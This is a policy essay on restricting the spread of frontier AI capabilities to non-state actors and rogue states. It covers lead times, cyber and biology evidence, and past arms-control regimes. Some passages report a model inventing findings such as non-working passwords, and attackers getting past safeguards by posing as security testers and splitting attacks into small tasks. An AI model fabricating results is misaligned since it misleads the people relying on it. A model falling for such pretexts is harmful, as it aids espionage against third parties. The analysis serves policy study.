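# International cooperation to keep advanced AI from non-state actors and rogue states

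## What is to be kept from whom, and how AI capabilities spread

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to people or governments that did not have it before. Nonproliferation, the branch of arms control that tries to stop this spread, dealt for decades with uranium, chemical precursors and pathogens. It now also has to deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, because they may help a user break into computer networks or design a disease. Developers in the United States and China build the vast majority of these models, which makes these countries the producer states. Nonproliferation restrictions aim at non-state actors, people or groups that do not act for a government, and at "rogue states", a contested name for governments that others judge hostile and unrestrained by international rules.

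Keeping a model from someone is an unusual task because a model is a file. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the system can produce humanlike text. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model if they have enough compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. American developers generally keep their best weights on private servers and sell hosted access, which lets customers send requests over the internet without ever possessing the model. Hosting lets the developer apply safeguards, which refuse, detect or block dangerous use. The developer of an open-weight model posts the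 weights for anyone to download, and a person who runs the model privately can remove the safeguards.

Restricting access to frontier models provides lead time, the months between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its availability without restriction. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well at hacking as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months, and treaties usually take longer than that to negotiate.

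### Three kinds of recipient

Individuals and small groups have little money and no organisation behind them, yet they can run a good model at home. Using data up to August 2025, the research group Epoch AI calculated that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as capable as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, since developers of small open models tend to tune them to the standard tests. Individuals and small groups can also buy hosted access to frontier models. Kyle Chan puts the cost at several hundred dollars in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue on AI and security. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of test performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

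A lone person still lacks laboratory space, helpers and practice. A model can write out a procedure, but someone has to obtain the materials and make it work. Chan worries that models will also help with sourcing materials, carrying out the laboratory steps and dispersing a pathogen, which would otherwise be a key bottleneck. What to restrict depends partly on the evidence of how much models already help with these tasks.

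Organised criminals and terrorists can also bring money and staff. According to Barnett, a frontier model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of just a few. Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a large drug cartel or a successful extortion gang could afford a small cluster. The group could then run the biggest open-weight models in secret and retrain them for its own purposes. Chan describes hundreds or thousands of AI agents searching for security holes in parallel. Training a frontier model from scratch is far beyond such a group. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

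Armed groups also learn skills that they cannot download. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes two ways they learn tactics from wars between states. Fighters travel to the conflict zone and train there, or a government equips a proxy. Both convey practical knowledge, such as how to evade countermeasures. Cartels are already gaining skills with small piloted drones this way. The skills transferred so far are conventional, and the paper's concern about coordinated AI-driven swarms is a projection from them.

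Hostile governments have money, intelligence services, front companies that can buy chips, and territory where their engineers can work undisturbed. But few could match spending of close to $40 billion a year, the annual rate implied by Anthropic's third-quarter spending. Theft is much cheaper, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges that corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. A government that obtains a model can also hand it to a proxy, so restrictions designed only with terrorists in mind would overlook states both as recipients and as possible suppliers to terrorists.

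### Who counts as a rogue state

International law has no category of rogue state. *Rogue States* (Minnerop, 2002) traces the term to American policy after the Cold War. President Clinton applied it to Iran and Libya in 1994. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright replaced it with "states of concern" in June 2000, but the Bush administration brought it back. Minnerop found that only a few other governments, such as Britain and Ukraine, had used the term officially, while France, Russia and China had criticised it, largely because it was used to justify an American missile defence programme. Most states recognised no class of especially dangerous countries, and the label did not lower the legal threshold for military intervention. Minnerop warned, however, that it could still influence how governments weigh the evidence that determines whether an intervention is legitimate.

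The label did have a legal counterpart inside the United States. American officials reserved it for countries on the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism, which dates from 1979. Listed countries face export restrictions, financial sanctions and the loss of immunity in certain American lawsuits. In 2002 the list held North Korea, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Sudan, Cuba and Syria. Membership changes with diplomatic relations. The United States removed Syria on 24 August 2026, leaving Iran, Cuba and North Korea on the list (Watkins, 2026, *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor designation after 47 years*).

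Other governments have used the term "rogue state" for their own adversaries. Turkey's president called Greece one in 1999, though both countries were NATO members. In 2020 the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, called China a "rogue actor", and China's cooperation matters most here. An agreement that needs China's signature can hardly adopt an American list of rogue states. It would have to define forbidden recipients by their conduct, or have only the narrower aim of keeping AI from non-state actors, as all the Brookings essays do.

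### Six routes by which a capability spreads

The easiest route is to become a customer. A person signs up for hosted access and gets the model to help with an attack, either by disguising the purpose or by breaking the safeguards. The company that hosts the model can close this route, and its government can require it to, because the company sees the requests and can check identities and refuse or cancel accounts. But a user expelled by an American company can open an account with a Chinese one, or vice versa. Chan uses the term "safety arbitrage" for malicious users seeking the least restrictive system in either country. He proposes common rules on what models may output on cyber, chemical and biological topics, and sharing information about users who have tried to misuse them. In a companion essay, Zheng Lefeng argues for cooperation beyond the United States and China, because AI resources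 are too dispersed for a bilateral arrangement to cover.

Someone who steals a model's weights can use it without a company monitoring them. Developers can make theft harder, with help from their own government's counter-intelligence services, but they have many copies to guard because ordinary training spreads the weights over many chips and saves numerous intermediate versions. There is also no remedy after a theft, since Barnett describes verifiable deletion of weights as an unsolved problem, and even a thief who deleted a stolen model could not prove it to others. One country can improve security only at companies under its own law, while comparable weights are held in the other producer state and the thieves may work from a third. As *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes, a government that has extracted secrets could guard them against further spread, which a criminal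 group with something to sell has less reason to do.

Model weights can spread without theft when a developer chooses to publish them. The developer's government can forbid or delay publication, but no one can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. American law does not reach a company in Hangzhou or Beijing, and Scientific American reports that Chinese leaders have embraced open release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, with its weights due to follow by 27 July. Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 produced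 none. However, Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help when it was told to do so and given a foothold in the network. These results are compatible with a lag of only 4 to 7 months, because when a skill appears suddenly at the frontier, models half a year behind can fail every task that the newest ones pass, then catch up soon after.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a serious case against restricting open-weight models. It argues that such restrictions, on their own, move the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern, and that weights resemble encryption software more than centrifuges. It proposes controlling hardware instead. The argument is strongest where an equivalent model is already in circulation, because a ban would then mainly inconvenience people who obey the law. It is weaker for a capability that nobody has published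 yet, because people have no hidden substitute to turn to.

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. A developer can do this without the original model's weights, but it needs hosted access, many queries and the chips to train on the answers. The original model's host can look for suspicious patterns of use and close the accounts. Only the copying developer's own government can forbid the training or the sale of the resulting model. If the developer publishes that model, everyone gains access to abilities that were previously protected by one company's safeguards. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at exploits, but this is conjecture about one model and doesn't show how much capability spreads this way.

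A state with enough money can try to acquire chips and train a model itself. The main tools against this are export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreigners. They work better for chips than for files, because chips are physical and a few factories make virtually all the advanced ones. Those factories, and the makers of the lithography machines and memory they depend on, are in several countries, so no single government controls the whole supply chain. Smugglers can also buy chips legally in one country and ship them to another. The usual response is a supplier regime, in which the states that make a sensitive technology apply common export rules, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does for nuclear materials.

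Chip controls also become less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 of the same chips in two years at the low end of that range, and fewer than 30 at the high end. The range is too wide to plan around, but even the low end would enable many more governments to train a present-day frontier model before the end of the decade. Advances in spreading one training run over many small sites would also make the chips harder to find.

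Research know-how spreads through papers, leaks and researchers who take it with them. Developers can stop publishing their methods and limit which employees see them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that outsiders would then have only what the open-source community can work out, perhaps several months behind the frontier. Governments can also impose secrecy by law. The paper cites as precedent the US Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment someone conceives them. But such a law would not bind scientists in other countries, and researchers can emigrate. According to Barnett, few people can currently advance the frontier, so the authorities might notice a secret programme that recruited them. They would lose this advantage if AI systems could do the research themselves.

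### Compute, information and AI security

The best-known statement of the nonproliferation aim is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. *Superintelligence Strategy* combines nonproliferation with two other policies, which are deterrence by the threat of sabotage, and economic and military competitiveness. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, while great powers keep theirs. They argue that deterrence can restrain a superpower's intentions, but that rogue actors are less predictable, so others have to limit what rogue actors can do.

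Compute security means treating advanced chips as governments treat enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, and trusted buyers could earn an exemption if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors, aided by tamper-evident cameras, would check that the chips on site match the declared stock and that old chips have been scrapped. Software on each chip could report the chip's location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to tell which country it is in, and shut the chip down if its authorisation lapsed. The case for these controls rests on a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute that went into a model and the model's performance on standard tests.

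Hendrycks and colleagues argue that companies should secure weights and research ideas against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but should not try to secure them against the most capable states. They consider security against superpowers implausible. It could take years and would mean removing much of the workforce, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They regard publication as potentially a far greater threat than theft by a rival, and propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist.

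The third element, AI security, covers hosted models. Developers would train them to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after an identity check. Governments would test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. The proposal favours legal liability over licensing as the incentive, on the grounds that good practice changes every year and most agencies could not keep up. It assumes that each defence will let some misuse through, so it relies on several in succession. The aim is to gain time to harden infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

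The uranium comparison is the weakest part of the plan. A bomb needs the same amount of uranium every year, while the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three annually, and a trained model can be copied. Zheng similarly objects that material controls cannot do for AI what they did for nuclear weapons, because AI is neither a high-threshold nor a centralised technology and commerce has spread it widely. Chip licensing makes sense against a pariah state that wants to train its own model, but it does little to stop a gang from running a downloaded one. The plan's own example of diversion, a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China, concerns a great power, so the measures meant for rogue actors overlap with those meant for a rival.

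Because the paper sets a limited goal for information security, its plan needs Chinese cooperation even if every American measure works, though it leaves this largely implicit. If American companies cannot keep their weights from China, whether those weights reach terrorists depends partly on how well China guards them and what Chinese developers publish. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to cooperate out of self-interest, as Washington, Moscow and Beijing did on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

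### Four layers of cooperation

The innermost layer of cooperation is between developers and their own governments. Companies hold the model weights and can see how their models are misused, while intelligence agencies know how foreign hackers work but seldom tell private firms. Most work on safeguards and preventing theft starts with this domestic cooperation, and a country that has not established it has little to offer other countries.

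Allies run essential parts of the chip supply chain, host data centres and buy access to the models, so they decide whether an export control holds, and they bear some of its cost. Rivals, in practice the United States and China, have to agree on the publication of model weights, minimum safeguards for hosted models, and how to warn each other about dangerous users. Qi Haotian, also writing for Brookings, recommends starting with small, separate steps that require no agreement on political values, such as parallel safeguards on chemical and biological outputs.

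All other states make up the outermost layer. Chips pass through their ports and attackers operate from their territory, often where police and regulators lack the means to act. For this reason, Zheng considers cooperation between the two producers necessary but far from sufficient. Qi warns that relying on restriction alone would widen the technology gap with developing countries, whose help is needed. Barnett thinks a wider regime could plausibly grow from an agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. That becomes harder as more countries develop advanced AI and fewer of them align with either power.

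## Deciding which capabilities to restrict and for how long

Governments cannot cooperate on a restriction until they agree on what it covers. The practical approach is to restrict individual capabilities, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. A ban on "dangerous AI" is too vague for a licensing officer to apply, and a ban on whole models would also take away programming help, translation and medical advice. To justify restricting a capability, governments need evidence that models give attackers something they would otherwise lack.

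### Evidence from cyberattacks

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets, and Claude mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates from the speed and volume of requests that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

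The group got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a model can save a well-resourced team a lot of work, but it does little to show that a beginner could use one to carry out cyber espionage. The figures also rest on Anthropic's own logs.

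Controlled tests show the trend more clearly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises results published in March 2026 by the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security. Over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company to completing more than half of it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack. The models did much worse at reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code, and they made enough noise on the network that defenders could detect them fairly easily. But by July, when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, the strongest closed models were completing a 32-step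 attack of this kind in six or seven attempts out of ten.

### Who has used AI, and for what

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage campaign that Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard, a group of state hackers. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and focused particularly on military drones. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malicious software and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow spies down by publishing ways to recognise their tools, but this kind of automation makes that much less effective.

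Criminals have made similar gains in speed. Anthropic found several users it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a loose collective that steals data and demands money to keep it private. One of them broke into a software provider and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another intrusion, the attacker went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. One attacker used an AI account key stolen from a victim to run further attacks for about three weeks, so an identity check on the account holder would have found a legitimate business.

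The same report also describes individuals with no organisation behind them. CyberScoop mentions Chinese undergraduates who ran a workshop for producing exploits, and Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen keys to keep up a campaign against several victims. In a separate study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise AI agents into a working system, rather than in technical skill. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of the accounts used AI for the more ordinary task of making offensive tools such as malware.

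The evidence on the governments that Washington calls rogue states is more scattered. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, which earned their government money despite sanctions. A model with no hacking ability could have helped with most of this fraud. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* says that the 2026 cases include some tied to Iran and Yemen. Evidence on terrorist groups is harder to find. Anthropic's opening list of the actors it caught includes suspected state groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals, but it names no terrorist organisation. The argument for restricting capabilities to keep them from terrorists still rests mostly on forecasts from what criminals with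 similar means can do.

Anthropic warns that it chose its most notable cases and that they are not typical. It also sees only its own customers, so attacks run on privately held open-weight models would be missing. Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos models. The extra safeguards may have kept attackers away. But models below the top tier were good enough for espionage and extortion, so restricting only the strongest models would not have stopped either.

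### Evidence from biology

Two randomised studies from 2026 suggest how much the need for laboratory work limits the help that AI models give in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, the other only the internet, and both attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together model work with viruses. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially.

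*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on biology work that people can do at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. About nine in ten participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

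The two results are compatible if models supply knowledge much better than they supply manual skill. Restrictions could then focus on planning and design, where models add a lot of help, and rely on the people who control materials and equipment to limit laboratory work. But both studies tested models that are now well behind the frontier, so the laboratory result may not hold for the models of late 2026. WDBO reports that Anthropic has since strengthened its latest models' safeguards against biological research that could also be used to make weapons.

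### How much lead time there is

The lag between closed and open-weight models sets an upper limit on lead time, unless governments also restrict publication. Recent estimates of that lag range from about two to ten months.

For hacking, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives Epoch AI's estimate of October 2026. The scores behind it are in an issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, by Mantell and Stewart (2026). GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

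The lag looks shorter for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of the best open-weight model and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier.

Part of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from the dates on which the lags were measured. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, but it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch likewise counted back from mid-October, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. Counted from each model's release, the estimates are about two months for general ability and four or five for hacking. They also concern different models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights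 were not yet public when Epoch made its comparison.

The measured lag also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the test questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private. A developer can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests probably understate the lag. The lag is also greater on longer tasks. The low end of UK AISI's 4 to 7 months comes from 70 short hacking tasks and the high end from a long simulated attack, although the institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the general lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that models can complete.

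These estimates count from the date a closed model goes on public sale. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would give them more warning than the figures suggest. That extra time helps others only if the company tells someone. Theft of the model's weights would eliminate the lead. Three to seven months is a reasonable planning range for hacking, but counting on the upper end would be unwise. There is no comparable estimate for biology here, and UK AISI says its cyber results support no conclusions about other capabilities.

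### Falling costs and a moving frontier

A capability spreads further as it gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the standard account. Better methods and chips let more people afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and let the richest developers reach new levels (the performance effect). The richest developers therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and everyone else gets it later. The paper concludes that governments should use the interval to prepare for wide availability or, for especially dangerous capabilities, to intervene in the spread.

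Prices in 2026 fit that account. UK AISI calculated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, around $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. An attacker could make 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the cost of one with Opus. Meanwhile, closed models kept improving, and by October the best scored 171 on Epoch's cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. According to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, the British government said in April 2026 that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. A model 6.5 months behind would have about a third of the frontier's capability on that measure at the faster rate, and more than half at the slower rate.

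Having a better model than an attacker protects against some dangers but not others. In hacking, a defender with a newer model can find and repair a flaw before an attacker with an older one discovers it. But a model that can guide someone through making a pandemic virus remains just as dangerous after a better model appears, and falling costs make that problem steadily worse unless other defences improve.

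### What a delay buys

A simple model shows how to put a value on lead time. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements. Suppose that defenders start work when a capability first appears, and that the share of systems they have protected after t months is

D(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

Here τ (tau) describes how slow the defence is. If τ is 6 months, defenders protect half of all systems in a little over four months, and each further gain takes longer because the easy systems come first. A lead of 6.5 months then protects about 66 per cent of systems before attackers get the capability, and a lead of 12 months about 86 per cent. Slower defence changes the result considerably:

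| Lead time | τ = 6 months | τ = 12 months | τ = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 22% | 12% |
| 6.5 months | 66% | 42% | 24% |
| 12 months | 86% | 63% | 39% |

With τ at 12 months, a year's delay protects slightly fewer systems than a 6.5-month delay did at the faster pace. Halving τ, the time defenders need, has the same effect as doubling the lead, because only the ratio of the two matters. By the same formula, protecting 90 per cent of systems takes about 14 months if τ is 6, and about 28 months if τ is 12, several times the lead that open-weight models currently allow.

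An extra month of delay is most valuable when τ, which measures how long defenders need, is close to the lead time already secured. Defenders who need only a month or so will have finished before the extra time begins, and one more month makes little difference to those who need many years. If defenders start three months late because they have no access to the model or do not know what it can do, a 6.5-month lead protects 44 per cent of systems instead of 66 per cent, and a three-month lead protects none.

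The share of systems protected also overstates safety, because attackers can look for the unprotected ones. Even a group that tried 30 targets at random, as many as in the 2025 espionage campaign, would find about ten unprotected after a lead of 6.5 months and about four after a lead of a year.

Little is known about how fast defenders work, but 2026 provided some evidence. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits on its own, and at first gave access mainly to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. That is a large number for about five months, but Anthropic is judging its own programme, and vulnerabilities still have to be fixed after they are found.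 Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI already finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

Publishing a software fix can temporarily help attackers, because anyone can study it to work out what was wrong, and users remain exposed until the update reaches them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. Restricting frontier models for longer would not prevent this, since GLM-5.3 is already public, but software makers can reduce the time users are exposed by shipping fixes sooner.

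A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, takes reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, because more people are repairing the internet. Lambert also expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. If so, τ for the internet as a whole is probably longer than the current lead, even if it is shorter for a well-run software company.

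### Restriction or adaptation

Some researchers conclude that preventing the spread of AI capabilities is the wrong aim. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the cost of reaching any particular capability falls so quickly that controls would have to become increasingly intrusive to contain it, eventually extending to ordinary computers. Toner would instead treat the time before a capability becomes widespread as an "adaptation buffer" in which society builds its defences.

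In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that nonproliferation can be enforced. They think trying to enforce it would concentrate AI in a few companies, creating single points of failure and weakening everyone else. They also argue that a model often has too little information to identify a harmful request, because the same email text can be used for marketing or fraud. They think fraudulent emails are better stopped by the recipient's mail system, which can check where an email came from and what it links to.

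Much of the cyber evidence supports them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-driven campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Fixing these works whichever model attackers use, and needs no agreement with China. The British government advises businesses to take the same steps against AI attacks as against other cyber threats. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how AI can also help defenders harden systems and detect attacks.

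But it is easy to declare a capability lost too early. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for AI-driven attacks. Uren (2026) took this as recognition that nobody could restrict offensive AI to benign users any longer, and considered the debate about access to Mythos moot because open-weight models had caught up. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, however, judged that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3 did not come out until August, so Uren was right about the direction but at least two months early. Two months is a substantial part of a lead that lasts three to seven months.

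The strongest reply to Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor accepts most of their argument. The value of delay depends on how defenders use it, and a government that restricts a capability without funding repairs gains little beyond a few months without the harm. But adaptation takes time, which restriction can provide. Toner's buffer exists partly because American companies keep their best weights private. The remaining disagreement is about whether a longer buffer justifies the restrictions needed to get it, and the worked example suggests that the answer differs from one capability to another. Software makers can repair a browser in weeks and distribute the fix automatically, whereas vaccines, protective equipment and better ventilation take years to develop and install. Where defence is that slow, a few months of lead accomplish little, so governments have to choose between a much longer restriction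 and accepting the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about enforcement matter most for the longer restriction, because it has to withstand more years of falling costs.

### Criteria for choosing what to restrict

The severity of the possible harm should count most. A capability that could contribute to a pandemic justifies action on thinner evidence than one that makes fraud cheaper, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people and no one could reverse it. Data theft does damage too, but it usually happens one organisation at a time and leaves governments a chance to learn and respond.

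Another consideration is how much a model adds to the help the same person could already get. Measuring this requires a comparison group, as in the biology trials, which should have access to open-weight models as well as search engines. By this measure, the case for restricting help with basic malware is weak, since attackers have plenty of tools and many models can write it. The case is strong for planning biological work at a computer, judging by the fourfold gain in accuracy. These assessments go out of date quickly, because the added help falls to nearly nothing when somebody publishes an equally capable model.

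The right kind of restriction depends on how useful a capability is for defense. Finding flaws in software takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them, so withholding that capability from everyone would leave the flaws in place for the next model to find. Giving defenders access first and then opening it to others in stages preserves more of the benefit. Relatively few people need detailed help with making a dangerous pathogen more transmissible, and a developer can check who they are, so society loses much less from a tight restriction.

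Finally, a test has to be able to detect the capability, or neither a regulator nor a foreign government can tell whether a model falls under the rule. The result can depend on how the test is designed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack in which a model earns partial credit at each of nine milestones and may process up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A test that counted only complete attacks would have given every public model zero in the British results of March 2026, and governments would have missed the sixfold improvement. A smaller token budget could hide an ability that an attacker with more money would find. The tests could also overstate a model's ability, because UK AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

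The speed of testing also matters. The laboratory trial in biology ran over the summer of 2025, and its results appeared the following year. That took longer than the whole lead time on current estimates, so regulators will have to rely on quick computer-based tests to impose a restriction and use slower trials to decide whether to keep it.

On these criteria, help with designing pandemic pathogens is the best candidate for a long restriction, even though the evidence from laboratories is still weak. Autonomous intrusion into well-defended networks merits a short restriction, reviewed every two or three months, with a list of repairs for defenders to complete in the meantime. The restriction should end when the repairs are finished or when an equally capable model is free to download, whichever comes first. Basic malware and persuasive emails are better left to ordinary security measures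 and the police.

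## Choosing a form of cooperation: what earlier arms and technology controls achieved

A government that has decided which capabilities to restrict needs other governments to restrict them too. Earlier negotiators tried four forms of cooperation against the spread of weapons. A treaty can give states access to a technology if they give up its military use. Exporting states can form a supplier regime. The UN Security Council can order every state to police people on its own territory. Willing states can agree to stop and search suspicious cargo.

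| Arrangement | Members | Decisions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | About 190 states | Consensus at review conferences, usually every five years | Inspections, with referral to the Security Council |
| CoCom (1950–94) | 17 | Unanimity, including on individual sales | National law, plus American pressure |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | 48 | Consensus | National licensing |
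| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | 35 | Consensus | National licensing |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | 42 | Consensus | National licensing |
| Proliferation Security Initiative (2003) | 116 | Each state decides for itself | Searches and seizures under existing law |
| Resolution 1540 (2004) | Every UN member | Security Council vote; its committee acts if no member objects | Legally binding, but the committee cannot punish anyone |

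### How each form worked

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states that tested a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. Every other member agrees not to acquire them, accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and gets access to civilian nuclear technology. Most governments signed. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining in 1991. But the treaty binds only its members. Pakistan never signed, so it broke no treaty by building a bomb, as Breivik and Toft point out in *The A. Q. Khan network* (2007). North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

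The treaty is also hard to update. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the May conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA inspection. The treaty remains in force, but the next review conference is not until 2031. An AI agreement that its members could revise only every five years would be out of date most of the time.

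Supplier regimes are smaller and more flexible. The main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Breivik and Toft write that suppliers' insistence on full IAEA supervision limited what Pakistan could import. But the group's rules are voluntary, and in 2008 it exempted India from its main condition even though India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

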